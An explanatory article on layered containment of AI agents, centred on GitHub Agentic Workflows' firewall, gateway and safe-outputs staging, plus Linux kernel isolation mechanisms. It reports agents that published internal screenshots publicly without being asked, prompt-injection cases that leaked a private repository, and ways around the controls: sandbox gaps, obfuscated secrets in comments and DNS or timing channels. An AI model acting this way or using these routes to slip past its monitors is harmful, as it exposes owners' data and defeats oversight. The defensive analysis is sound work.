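# Containing AI agents in layers: kernel isolation, privileged helper containers and isolated tool servers

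## What an agent runtime is made of and what it has to trust

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model reads a task, produces text that names a command or a tool, receives the result as more text, and repeats this until the task is complete. Software teams use agents to sort bug reports, repair failing tests and update documentation. This work requires a machine with files, a network connection and usually some credentials. The *agent runtime* is the software and machines that run an agent and carry out its commands and tool calls. Its design largely determines how much damage a bad command can do.

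GitHub Agentic Workflows is a useful runtime to examine because its makers have published what they assume and depend on. GitHub (2026) released it in public preview on 11 June 2026. It runs on GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated jobs in response to events in a code repository. A user describes a task in plain language, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary Actions workflow, the file that defines the jobs.

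### One request from start to finish

Suppose a stranger opens an issue (a public bug report) saying that a project's tests fail with the newest version of a library. The project's owners have set up a workflow that investigates such reports and proposes fixes.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop of an agent runtime. The runtime joins standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the incoming request into a list of messages, and sends the list to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the runtime parses it, runs the tool, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. The loop ends when the model signals completion or reaches a step limit. Because the runtime runs the tools, everything the model does to files or networks goes through ordinary software, where ordinary security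 methods apply.

Here the first reply contains a command that runs the tests, and the runtime starts a process, which is a running program. A process can calculate in its own memory, but to open a file, send data or start another program it needs the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, processes, files and devices for every other program. The processor enforces this division by running ordinary programs in *user mode*, which blocks direct access to devices and to the kernel's memory. The kernel runs in *kernel mode*, without those limits. A *system call* is a user-mode program's request for the kernel to do something, such as read a file, and the kernel checks the request before acting. The kernel skips most permission checks for *root*, the administrator's account.

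The tests run in a *container*, a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Containers on one machine share its kernel, while a *virtual machine* has its own. Software called a *hypervisor* runs virtual machines and keeps them apart with the processor's help. GitHub executes each Actions job on a *runner*, which is a new virtual machine each time, except that single-CPU runners are containers on a shared virtual machine. Agentic Workflows then places the agent in a container inside the runner.

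The tests need the new library, so the command tries to download it. The agent's container has no open route to the internet, so its web traffic passes through a *proxy*, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. In GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the proxy is an established program named Squid, which runs in a *firewall container* with a list of permitted domains. A workflow that installs Python packages has to list the Python package sites, because the firewall drops requests to unlisted domains.

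Next the model requests the discussion under an older issue. The agent gets this text from GitHub's servers through a *tool server*, a program that offers operations such as reading issues or searching code. Agents and tool servers usually communicate over the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a shared format for such calls. The call travels through the proxy to a *gateway*, which starts each tool server in a separate container and forwards calls to it. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, only the gateway has access to the tool servers' credentials. Similarly, an API proxy holds the key to the model provider's service and forwards the agent's requests to it. The firewall, the gateway and the API proxy are *privileged helper containers*, trusted containers with powers that the agent lacks.

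Once the agent has a fix, it tries to open a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's code. The agent's job has read-only permission, so the runtime saves the proposal as a file. After the agent exits, a series of fixed filters can limit the number of proposals and remove secrets, and a separate AI model checks the output for threats. A later job with write permission then submits whatever has passed.

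### Why a well-meant agent counts as untrusted code

The issue in this example came from a stranger, and its text went into the same message list as the owners' instructions. *Prompt injection* exploits this mixing. An attacker puts instructions in material the agent will read, and the model follows them as though its operator had written them.

Pirch and colleagues compare the problem with an older one in computer hardware. Attackers used to load programs into memory as data and then get the processor to run them. The remedy was to let the operating system mark regions of memory that the processor must not execute. A language model's input has no equivalent mark, and current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The researchers therefore treat the model as completely untrusted, like a computer user who may fall for a phishing message and whose mistakes the operating system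 has to withstand.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models increasingly resist instructions hidden in the text of a pull request. Yet in its tests of eleven attack scenarios on live GitHub Actions workflows for agents from four providers, every provider's agent fell to at least one high-severity attack. In the most serious cases, the workflow itself loaded a configuration file from an outsider's unreviewed contribution as the operator's own instructions. A model that obeyed its operator more reliably would be no safer against these attacks and might well be more vulnerable.

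These set-ups were exposed because each workflow started without a maintainer's approval, and for one provider the team changed the trigger to make secrets available to outside contributions. Still, workflows of this general type are common. In September 2026, a code search found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action alone, though this count doesn't measure how many are open to attack.

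Isbarov and colleagues also tested 69 attack channels in practice; 14 worked and 55 failed. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's tools, classed ten of the 14 working attacks as harmless because it does not reproduce the stored credentials of a real runner. It also predicted success for eight channels that actually failed. The team deliberately included channels that the infrastructure blocks, so the 55 failures don't show how safe runtimes are in general. But the same injected instruction can be harmless on one machine and disastrous on another, depending on software that the model's developer may never have seen.

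In July 2026 the security firm Noma Labs showed that a crafted public issue could lead an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to fetch a file from a private repository and post it as a public comment. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents this as a flaw in the product, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts much of the blame on a workflow with excessive permissions. Both descriptions fit, because the researchers had given the workflow read access across their own repositories and permission to comment publicly, and the model's built-in refusals then failed. The agent used access it already had, and neither article reports a container breach.

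Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports an investigation by the security firm Glow Labs into agents that developers had asked to prove that a visual fix worked. GitHub's image upload for pull requests works only in a browser, and the agents worked from a command line, so some of them published the screenshots in public repositories instead. Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including customer billing records. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the security team missed the leak because the agent ran on a developer's laptop and posted to a personal account. A network rule or a read-only credential could have stopped the uploads, but a filter for malicious prompts would not have, because nobody had injected any.

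GitHub says its designers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, communicate over unintended channels and misuse its legitimate ones. This assumption covers all of these cases, so the designers need not decide whether the cause is an attacker, a bug or an overeager attempt to finish the job.

### The single trust domain of an ordinary job

An ordinary Actions job offers little protection against such behaviour. By default, all its programs run in one *trust domain*, meaning that no effective barrier stops any of them from reading or altering what the others use.

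GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources* describes the standard Linux and macOS virtual machines, where any command can become root without a password. Each step works in a directory whose contents later steps can read, and the home directory may contain credentials left over from a login. Depending on the workflow, a runner may also receive a token for the repository, cloud credentials, keys for publishing packages and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). Many of these are in environment variables and configuration files that every process in the virtual machine can see.

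The shared domain is reasonable for fixed scripts, and GitHub calls it a feature. Someone wrote each step in advance and could review it, and the steps combine easily and run at full speed. Even so, a script that installs a stranger's package has always run that stranger's code with the same access. With an agent, that risk is routine, because the agent chooses its commands while the job is running, partly based on text that anyone may have written.

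The runner's virtual machine separates the job from GitHub's other customers, but it doesn't separate the agent from the secrets, because both are inside it. Agentic Workflows therefore also divides the job itself, using containers, helpers and separate stages that GitHub sorts into substrate, configuration and plan layers.

### Trusted and trustworthy

The *trusted computing base* of a security property is everything that must work correctly for that property to hold. Strictly speaking, a runtime has no single trusted computing base, because different properties depend on different parts. For example, the rule that an agent may contact only listed domains depends on Squid, but the rule that an agent cannot read another container's memory does not.

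GitHub says its lowest layer includes the processor, the memory management unit (the circuitry that keeps programs' memory apart), the kernel, the container runtime (the software that sets up containers) and the three privileged helpers. It says a flaw in the hypervisor could also break the isolation.

"Trusted" here means only that a property depends on the component. A component is *trustworthy* if there is good reason to rely on it, such as careful review, thorough testing or a proof. A component can be one without the other. A gateway written last month becomes trusted as soon as it holds credentials, whatever its quality. A compiler used for decades may be very trustworthy, but no isolation property should depend on it when it runs inside the agent's container. The dangerous parts are those that are trusted without being trustworthy, and a builder can improve them or make less depend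 on them. Pirch and colleagues point out that moving code out of the core helps only if the code ends up with fewer privileges and the core controls how the two interact.

By this standard, an agent's model should stay outside the trusted computing base. GitHub's design mostly achieves this. The partial exception is the model that checks the agent's output for threats. It can block a submission, so any guarantee that relies on its verdict has a language model in its trusted computing base. By default it also uses the same AI engine as the workflow, so an input that misleads the agent may also mislead this check. The fixed filters and permission limits do not have this weakness.

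### Three requirements from 1972

The standard test for a component that enforces access rules comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The study reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away, but the panel considered a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run his own programs. An agent under prompt injection is in almost the same position.

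Its answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
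- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system could not qualify as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too big to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

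The requirements fit an agent runtime well because a runtime consists largely of such checkpoints. A kernel checks system calls, a firewall checks connections, and a gateway checks tool calls. A prompt instruction not to read secrets fails the requirement to resist tampering, because the agent that must obey it is the component under attack. GitHub's firewall is better protected because its setup process gives up the power to change network rules before it starts the agent.

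Gaps in coverage are harder to see. Microsoft found one in Claude Code Action in April 2026. The action could run shell commands in a sandbox stripped of credentials, which worked for those commands, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could reach an API key. Anthropic closed the gap within a week of the report. Pirch and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tried five attacks on the boundary between an agent's tools and its host machine. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that has no sandbox by default, and none succeeded against Nanobot, a smaller assistant, with its sandbox switched on. IronClaw and NemoClaw, two products that emphasise security, each failed to stop one attack, which the researchers attributed to minor mistakes.

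Today's runtimes do worst on size. The Linux kernel is many times larger than GCOS III, and every container on a machine depends on it, which is one argument for putting a smaller barrier around or beneath the kernel. The helpers are smaller, but Anderson's rule about exempt programs applies fully to them too. GitHub's gateway, for example, can tell Docker, the software that runs the containers, to start new ones. Any program that can do this is part of the security apparatus, even if its builders didn't intend it to be.

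Even a monitor that meets all three requirements enforces only the list of authorised uses that someone gave it. In the Noma Labs demonstration, the workflow had permission to read the private repository and to comment in public, so such a monitor would have allowed both.

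## Listing what each protection depends on

Anderson's requirements apply to one checkpoint at a time, and an agent runtime has many. To judge a whole runtime, a reviewer needs a list of its protections, with the component that enforces each one and everything that component relies on. Before writing the list, the reviewer has to identify the assets, what the attacker can do and already controls, and which threats the design assumes won't occur, because the protections can't be judged without this information.

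### Assets, adversary and exclusions

The obvious assets in the issue-fixing example are credentials: the key to the model provider's service, the tool servers' tokens and the token that can write to the repository. The code is also an asset, because other people will install it, as is any private text the agent can read. GitHub also wants to protect the maintainers' time, which a rogue agent could waste by opening many pointless issues and pull requests.

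Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, lists two assets that are easier to forget: the agent's stored memory and the audit trail that connects actions to people. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes a risk to memory in Agentic Workflows, where a run with untrusted input leaves false data in a shared cache and a more trusted run later reads it. To prevent this, GitHub gives each trust level its own branch of the cache.

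GitHub assumes an adversary who has taken over an untrusted component, such as the agent's container or a tool server, and can run any code there within that component's privileges. Besides the abuses that GitHub expects of any agent, this adversary may try to confuse the software that controls the workflow by departing from the expected sequence of steps. Narasimha similarly assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's tool calls once an injection succeeds. He also considers low-privilege insiders who use the agent to exceed their authority, and ordinary model errors that involve no adversary.

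GitHub assumes that the adversary does not compromise the hardware or break cryptographic primitives, the basic algorithms behind encryption, signatures and hashes. It also excludes attacks through side channels and covert channels. A *side channel* leaks information through a by-product of normal work, such as the time an operation takes. In a *covert channel*, two programs deliberately communicate through something not meant for communication. For example, one program might keep the processor busy or idle while the other measures its own speed.

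Each exclusion is also an assumption that some protection depends on. For example, GitHub's compiler pins reusable actions to a hash of their code, which doesn't protect against someone who can produce different code with the same hash.

### What each layer provides and how it fails

The *substrate layer*, at the bottom, enforces isolation between components. It separates their memory, divides processor time and other resources, controls system calls and privileged operations, and restricts communication to defined routes. GitHub says these protections hold even when an attacker runs arbitrary code in an untrusted container. To break them, the attacker needs a vulnerability in the firewall, the gateway, the container runtime, the kernel, the hypervisor or the hardware.

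That list of weak points omits the API proxy, although GitHub counts it among the privileged containers. This makes sense for memory isolation, which the proxy does not set up. But a list of what protects the model provider's key has to include the proxy, because the proxy holds the key.

The *configuration layer* consists of the files that define which containers start, which routes exist between them and which token goes into which container, along with the tools that interpret those files. GitHub treats tokens as imported capabilities, meaning that they are created elsewhere and their permissions limit what a component can do to the outside world. This layer fails when someone makes a mistake, grants excessive permissions or needs a rule that the file format cannot express. The broad read access in the Noma Labs demonstration was one such failure.

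The compiler catches some of these errors. In strict mode, it rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of domains. However, under GitHub's *Safe Update Specification*, the compiler should warn about changes in secrets, actions and certain triggers but keep compiling, so that protection depends on somebody reading the warning.

The *plan layer* divides the work into successive stages. For each stage, the compiler fixes which components run, what permissions they have, what data they produce and which later stages may use that data. This protection can fail if the plan is built wrongly, a stage is too permissive or the handover between stages is faulty. GitHub says the plan layer cannot make up for broken isolation or a token created with too many permissions. It can confine a compromised component to its own stage and whatever that stage passes on.

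GitHub claims that each layer limits the damage from failures *above* it. Protection in the other direction is much weaker. GitHub writes of the substrate: "If this layer fails, higher-level security guarantees may not hold." Secondary accounts sometimes miss this distinction. ByteByteGo's *The Security Architecture of GitHub Agentic Workflow* calls the layers independent and concludes that no single failure compromises the whole system. The lower layers do keep working in its examples, a failed plan and a configuration bug, but a kernel flaw would be a counterexample to its conclusion.

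### How a proposed change reaches the repository

The plan layer's main product is staged writing, which GitHub calls *safe outputs*. When the agent in the example has its fix, it calls a tool for creating pull requests. The safe-outputs server behind this tool checks the request's format and adds the request to a file. The agent gets a success message, which means only that the server has recorded the request.

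After the agent finishes, the job replaces known secrets in its output files and uploads them to artifact storage, where GitHub keeps files that one job passes to another. The specification rules out other routes for the agent's requests, such as a shared directory or a network connection, because artifact storage controls access and leaves a record. A detection job with no write permission then downloads the requests, the code changes and the original prompt, and uses a language model to check for leaked secrets and malicious code.

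If the verdict is favourable, the safe-outputs job runs with a write token. The specification requires the job to check the format of each request, then check the number of requests, then clean text and links, and finally check the target repository. The job must reject an invalid request before making any call to GitHub's API. If the agent has asked for more pull requests than the owners permit, the job rejects all of them. It also rejects requests aimed at another repository unless the owners have listed that repository.

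None of this guarantees that a person looks at the change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some configured outputs publish content or merge pull requests automatically. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a detected threat or a detector crash blocks the writes, but after a lesser warning a pull request still goes ahead, with a review requesting changes. Whether that review prevents a merge depends on the repository's branch rules. Owners can also switch detection off.

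An owner can avoid the staged route by granting the agent's job direct write permission or by adding a custom job that writes. GitHub describes both as separate trust boundaries that lack some of the safe-output protections. An owner can also add protection by making the write job wait for a named reviewer. GitHub's servers enforce that pause, so the agent cannot bypass it, though it can still mislead the reviewer.

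### Which machine runs the write job

A separate job is a much stronger boundary if it also runs on a separate machine. By default, the agent's job and the detection job both use the standard Linux runner, so on GitHub's hosted service each gets its own virtual machine.

The write job, by contrast, runs by default on a single-CPU runner, according to GitHub's *Self-Hosted Runners*. The write token therefore stays off the agent's virtual machine, but the job that uses it has only a container on a shared virtual machine. GitHub says each container provides "hypervisor level 2 isolation" but does not define the phrase, so the strength of the barrier between neighbouring containers is unclear. The container runs without elevated privileges, and the agent is meant to influence the job only through the files it left in artifact storage.

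Organisations can run jobs on their own machines instead of GitHub's hosted runners. Moving the agent there also moves the detection job, but the write job stays on GitHub's runner unless the owners change another setting. Because self-hosted machines persist between jobs, an attacker who escaped from the agent's container could leave something behind to capture the write token if the same machine later ran the write job. Keeping the write job on GitHub's runner or using a fresh machine for every job avoids this.

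### The dependencies, property by property

To fill in an entry, a reviewer can ask what would make a property fail while everything else worked. For example, the rule that the agent cannot read a tool server's token depends on the configuration putting the token in the right container and the kernel keeping the agent out of that container. But the agent can also see many of the runner's files, because it needs the compilers and other programs installed there. GitHub hides selected paths by covering them with empty directories. If someone leaves a token in a file outside those paths, the agent can read it without bypassing any protection.

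GitHub's summary table pairs each mechanism with a layer and the threats it addresses. The following list adds each mechanism's dependencies and the machines involved in the default hosted set-up. Every mechanism also relies on the hardware and cryptography that GitHub assumes are sound.

| Property | Enforcing component | Dependencies | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot read another container's memory | Kernel and memory management unit | Container runtime, hypervisor, correct container settings, helpers that can start or configure containers | Agent's virtual machine |
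| The agent cannot read a tool server's token | Kernel, with the gateway controlling the token | Container isolation, placement of the token, hidden file paths, a tool server that never returns the token | Agent's virtual machine |
| The agent cannot read the model provider's key | Kernel, with the API proxy holding the key | Container isolation, proxy code, hidden file paths, an agent program that supports the proxy | Agent's virtual machine |
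| The agent can contact only listed domains | Firewall container and kernel network rules | Proxy code, Docker's network, the domain list, an agent without power to change the rules | Agent's virtual machine |
| The agent can call only listed tools | Gateway | Gateway code, the tool list, no other route to the tool servers | Agent's virtual machine |
| The agent's job cannot write to the repository directly | GitHub's servers, which check the token's permissions | Read-only permissions in the compiled workflow, no stronger token in the agent's job | GitHub's servers |
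| No write reaches the repository unchecked | Detection job and safe-outputs job | Read-only agent token, job order, artifact storage, filter code, the detection model, no direct or custom write path | New virtual machine for detection, container on a shared virtual machine for writing |
| A person approves before anything is written (optional) | GitHub's approval rule | Correct job order, the reviewer's account and judgement, no other write path | GitHub's servers |

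This list differs most from a diagram of layers in its machine column. Memory isolation, both secrets, the domain list and the tool list involve different programs, but all of them rely on the kernel of one virtual machine. The limit on the agent's token does not rely on that kernel, because GitHub's servers check the token's permissions with every request. A kernel flaw on the runner therefore cannot turn a read-only token into one that can write.

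More of the protections depend on the configuration than on the kernel. Someone who can rewrite the workflow can grant write permission or remove the approval rule without attacking a container. According to the safe-outputs specification, a hash detects changes to the settings after compilation, but an attacker who controls the source repository can still change the workflow at will. The specification recommends branch protection, code review and signed commits. These controls belong in the list of dependencies, although runtime diagrams normally omit them.

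Writing down dependencies can also expose contradictions. In the specification's architecture diagram, the safe-outputs server has no access to GitHub's API. In a later passage about misleading files in the workspace, the same server holds a GitHub token and pushes changes. Pushing requires write permission, which the specification elsewhere limits to jobs that run after the agent. The passage may describe two separate stages as one, but a builder should check the compiled workflow to see whether the server holds a token, because the answer changes two rows of the table.

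### A Kubernetes design with layers of another kind

Kubernetes is a system for running containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Narasimha's reference architecture is for agents that operate such clusters, for example by restarting a failing service. It has seven layers:

- identity
- authorisation and admission
- execution isolation
- network
- tool mediation
- data and secrets
- runtime detection

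A governance layer for approvals and budgets spans all seven.

GitHub orders its layers by dependence, with the substrate at the bottom, while Narasimha groups controls by kind, so his layer numbers don't show what each layer depends on. His network and execution-isolation layers correspond roughly to GitHub's substrate, and approvals fit GitHub's plan layer. His identity layer depends on the same kernel as his isolation layer whenever a secret token is in a container's memory.

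The architecture's most useful addition is a second check on the same action. The agent can reach the Kubernetes API server, the program that handles every change to the cluster, only through a gateway that checks the tool's name and arguments in each call. The API server then applies its own rules. In one of Narasimha's examples, an attacker plants an instruction in a log entry to make the agent shut down a payment service by reducing it to zero copies. The gateway blocks the call, and if the gateway is misconfigured, the API server rejects the change.

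Narasimha counts three independent enforcement points in this example: the gateway, the API server, and a separate agent that reads the log and passes on a summary as quoted data. By his own principle that the model is not a security boundary, the quotation marks should not count, because they work only if a language model respects them. The gateway and the API server are better candidates because each makes its decision in ordinary software.

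Even that pair needs checking, because the sample API-server rule applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, while tool servers in another section make the changes under their own accounts. As printed, the rule would stop an agent that reached the API server directly but would not stop the same request from a tool server. In the component list, Narasimha does call for rules that cover tools as well, so the gap is in the sample and can be fixed in one line. A coverage chart that marks the threat as handled by both layers would not show the gap.

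The paper reports no measurements, and Narasimha says the coverage chart reflects his own assessment. He sensibly proposes testing each enforcement point by disabling the controls above it and seeing whether it prevents the harm by itself. A team could use this test to check a claim of independence on its own system.

### When leaving out covert channels is reasonable

GitHub's exclusion of covert channels is defensible for most repository work. A covert channel needs a sender that has the secret and a receiver that can send it out. On a hosted runner, the other software running in the agent's virtual machine is the job's own helpers and tool servers. A compromised agent that has read private text seldom needs a slow, hidden channel if it can put the text in a pull request.

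The exclusion matters more once a design closes the direct routes for moving data. By default, GitHub restricts workflows in private repositories from sending data to public destinations. A team might also separate a tool server that reads customer records from one that can reach the internet, and block any exchange between them at the gateway. If an attacker controlled both servers, the servers could still affect each other's timing through their shared processor, and GitHub's model gives no assurance about what data they could pass this way.

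A channel's slowness protects bulk data far better than it protects credentials. A random token of 40 letters and digits contains about 240 bits, so a channel that carries one bit per second could move it in four minutes. A gigabyte of customer records would take about 250 years.

Side channels are a more direct threat to the helpers' keys because they need no cooperating sender. An agent that shares a processor with the API proxy might learn something about the key without reading the proxy's memory. This risk is easier to accept when tokens expire quickly and permit little, and much harder when agents from different customers share a machine or one long-lived key opens many accounts.

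Some leaks are within the scope of GitHub's threat model but can still get past its protections. GitHub's threat model assumes an adversary may abuse legitimate channels, so it covers a secret posted in a public comment. But the redaction step looks only for exact secret values, and an agent could disguise the secret in the comment's wording. The escape of obfuscated credentials is an accepted risk in the specification. GitHub also limits the number and format of comments, but this doesn't restrict their meaning.

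Narasimha's design leaves a similar opening, which he partly acknowledges. The agent has to reach its model, so anything in its context can leave through the model provider's service, and he lists this as a remaining risk. His sample network rule also allows lookups of any domain name, and a lookup can carry data to whoever runs the server for that name.

A builder who accepts these exclusions should promise only that the agent cannot read a token directly or send it over an unlisted connection. GitHub's published model doesn't support the much stronger claim that the agent cannot learn the token. Data that must not leak even slowly is safer if it is kept off any machine where the agent runs.

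## Isolating memory, processes and resources with the kernel

Five of the table's eight protections rely on the kernel, which is Linux on GitHub's standard runner. It has to keep the agent, the helpers and the tool servers apart while they share the machine's processors, memory and disk. Programs such as Docker build a container from several older Linux mechanisms, each of which restricts something different. A container can therefore have strong protection for its memory but none against a neighbour that overloads the disk.

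### How the processor keeps memory apart

Programs use *virtual addresses* to refer to data. The memory management unit converts each one into a *physical address*, the data's real location in the memory chips. The kernel supplies the conversion rules in *page tables*. These divide memory into *pages*, often of 4 KiB, and record where each page is and whether the program may read, change or execute it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables*, every process has its own page tables.

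Suppose the gateway holds a token at some virtual address, and a compromised agent tries to read the same address:

1. The kernel gives the agent a turn on a processor and points the processor to the agent's page tables.
2. The agent's instruction supplies the address. The memory management unit looks for it in a small cache of recent conversions and, if it isn't there, searches the page tables. Linux uses up to five levels of tables, so one entry near the top can mark a huge range as unused.
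3. If the agent has data of its own at that address, the search leads to the agent's physical page, and the agent reads its own data.
4. If the tables have no entry for the address, or the entry forbids the attempted use, the memory management unit raises a *page fault*. The processor then stops the program and runs a function in the kernel.
5. The kernel checks for a harmless cause, such as a page that it had moved to disk, and repairs the entry if it finds one. Otherwise it sends the process a signal that usually ends it.

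No virtual address in the agent's process maps to the gateway's page, so the agent cannot refer to the token's location. The kernel also uses paging to hide the page tables from the process, as the tutorial *x86 paging* explains, so the agent cannot edit them to gain access. A process can only request changes through system calls, for example to obtain more memory, and the kernel decides whether to grant them.

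This restriction doesn't apply to the kernel, because it keeps a direct mapping of physical memory. An attacker who takes over the kernel can therefore read the memory of every process on the machine.

### Openings the kernel leaves on purpose

Every Linux process has this protection, including those in an ordinary Actions job. The job is still a single trust domain, because the kernel also provides ways for programs to reach each other, and any command in the job can become root and use them.

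*Shared memory* is one of these ways. The kernel can put the same physical pages in two processes' page tables at their request, so the processes can exchange data quickly. The rest of their memory stays private. However, either process can change the shared pages at any time, even after the other has checked a value but before it has used it.

Debuggers need more access because they have to stop another program, read its memory and sometimes alter it. Linux provides the ptrace system call for this. An ordinary process can usually use ptrace on another process with the same user ID, although some Linux distributions are stricter, and root can use it on almost any process. If the agent and the gateway ran as the same user with no other separation, the agent could read the gateway's token with an ordinary debugger.

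The directory /proc gives similar access through files. The kernel generates these files to describe running processes, and each process's entry gives access to its memory, environment variables, open files and root directory. Most of the sensitive entries have checks like those for ptrace. These checks matter because runtimes often pass secrets to programs in environment variables.

Mounted files are the most common gap in this isolation. *Mounting* a directory in a container makes it appear in the container's file tree, and a runtime can mount the same directory in several containers. The kernel checks permission when a program opens a file, not at each read. A program that inherits an open file from its parent can therefore use it even if it couldn't have opened the file itself.

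### Namespaces

A *namespace* gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine would otherwise share. Container runtimes use several, and an ordinary setting can undo most of them.

| Namespace | What the container gets | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Process IDs | A list of its own processes, so it cannot signal or debug others | Using the host's process list |
| Mounts | Its own file tree | Mounting a sensitive host directory |
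| Network | Its own addresses, ports and routes | Using the host's network |
| Inter-process communication | Its own shared-memory segments and message queues | Joining another container's namespace |
| Users | Its own user IDs, so root inside can be an ordinary user outside | Leaving the feature off, as Docker does by default |
| Host name | Its own machine name | Using the host's name, which has little effect on security |

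Together, the process-ID and mount namespaces prevent most of the exposure of other processes through /proc. The runtime mounts a new /proc in the container that lists only the container's processes. If someone mounts the host's /proc there instead, processes in the container can see all the host's processes.

Namespaces limit what a program can refer to, but not what it can do with what it can still see. Some resources also have no namespace. For example, all containers on a machine share one clock for the date and time, so another mechanism has to stop a root process in one container from changing the time for all of them.

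### User IDs and capabilities

The kernel usually decides whether a process can access a file by comparing the process's numeric user ID with the file owner's ID and checking the file's permissions. Root's ID is 0, and without a user namespace, root in a container has the same ID as root on the host. The container's other restrictions still apply, but if a host directory is mounted by mistake, a root process in the container can read and change nearly everything in it. An agent that runs as an ordinary user would still be limited by each file's permissions. User IDs don't protect two containers from each other if they use the same ID and share a directory.

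*Capabilities* divide root's power into about forty separate permissions. One lets a process change the network rules, and GitHub's firewall setup gives up this permission. Another lets a process change the clock. A third, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations, including mounting file systems and entering other namespaces, that a process with it has nearly full root power.

Compiling code and running tests usually require no capabilities. The sample agent container in Narasimha's architecture has none, and it runs as an ordinary user with a read-only system directory tree.

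A process that has lost its capabilities may be able to regain them by running a program such as sudo, which runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. The no_new_privs setting prevents this for a process and all its descendants, and no later command can switch it off.

A process can also gain privileges by creating a user namespace, which no_new_privs does not block. It normally needs no capability to do this, and the kernel gives it every capability inside the new namespace. Those capabilities apply only to what belongs to the namespace, but they let the process run kernel code that ordinary programs cannot reach, and a flaw in that code could expose the whole machine. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the manual for a Linux feature that lets programs restrict themselves, recommends controlling both the use of capabilities and the creation of namespaces, since controlling only one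 leaves this route open. An agent that doesn't need to build its own containers loses little if it is prevented from creating namespaces.

### Filtering system calls

A *seccomp filter* is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call. It receives the call's number and arguments and can allow the call, return an error or end the process. If the filter blocks a call, an attacker cannot use it to exploit a flaw in the kernel code behind it. The filter does not protect against flaws in the calls it allows, and a build needs calls that open files, start processes and use the network.

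Another weakness of filters is that they cannot allow a program to open one file and forbid it from opening another. When the program tries to open a file, the filter receives only the memory address where the file's name begins, and it cannot read the name stored there.

Linux can pause the call and pass the decision to a supervising program, which can read the name. Wang and Zheng (2026) explain in *Sandlock* why a simple version of this is unsafe. After the supervisor approves the call, the kernel reads the name from the program's memory again. Another thread in the program may have replaced the name in the meantime, in which case the kernel opens a file that the supervisor never approved.

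Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's sandbox for agents on developers' own computers, avoids the problem in two ways. For files, it uses rules inside the kernel, which apply to the file the kernel actually finds. For connections, the supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program cannot substitute another address. Sandlock also lets the supervisor see each command's name, but they treat this only as a warning sign, because an attacker can rename a program or write a new one that does the same thing.

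In Wang and Zheng's tests, a Sandlock sandbox starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for a Docker container. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Sandlock is this fast because it uses the host's kernel directly. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities, side channels and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's shared resources from their threat model.

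### Landlock and AppArmor

*Security modules* add checks inside the kernel when a process tries to use a file or another protected object. An administrator configures AppArmor by loading a profile that lists which files, capabilities and kinds of network access a program may use. Landlock needs no administrator, because any process can apply rules to itself. When both are running, an access must satisfy both modules as well as the ordinary file permissions.

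Landlock suits an agent runtime because a process can add restrictions but never remove them, and every program it starts inherits them. The runtime can therefore apply the rules just before it starts the agent. Landlock also restricts debugging, so a sandboxed process can use ptrace only on processes in its own sandbox or in one nested inside it. This protects an unrestricted gateway from the agent even if both have the same user ID.

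The rules leave several gaps:

- Network rules specify ports and not hosts. A rule that permits port 443 permits a connection to every secure website, so Landlock cannot replace the firewall container.
- Salaün lists operations that Landlock cannot yet restrict, including reading a file's size and dates and changing its owner or permissions.
- Files that were already open when the rules took effect keep their earlier access rights.
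- Many containers use OverlayFS, which combines several directories into one view. A rule on one of the original directories does not apply to the combined view.

The kernel's version also matters, since each new version of Landlock can restrict more. Salaün advises most programs to check which rules the kernel supports and apply those, because some protection is better than none. A rule against UDP traffic, which carries most domain-name lookups, would then work on a recent kernel but be skipped without warning on an older one. Wang and Zheng made Sandlock refuse to start if the kernel lacks the features it needs. Salaün's advice makes sense for a document viewer that millions of people run on different systems, but refusing to start is better for an agent runtime because its operator has to know which protections are present.

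### Why a chroot is not a boundary

The system call chroot changes which directory a process treats as the top of the file tree. If the new top is /srv/agent, a request for /etc/passwd leads to /srv/agent/etc/passwd. According to the Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*, the call affects only how the kernel looks up file names and is "not intended to be used for any kind of security purpose". Even so, people have often used it to confine processes.

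Even for files, the restriction is weak. The call does not change the process's current directory, which may lie outside the new tree, and it does not close open files. A process with root privileges can escape. An ordinary process may also escape if someone moves a directory it is using out of the tree.

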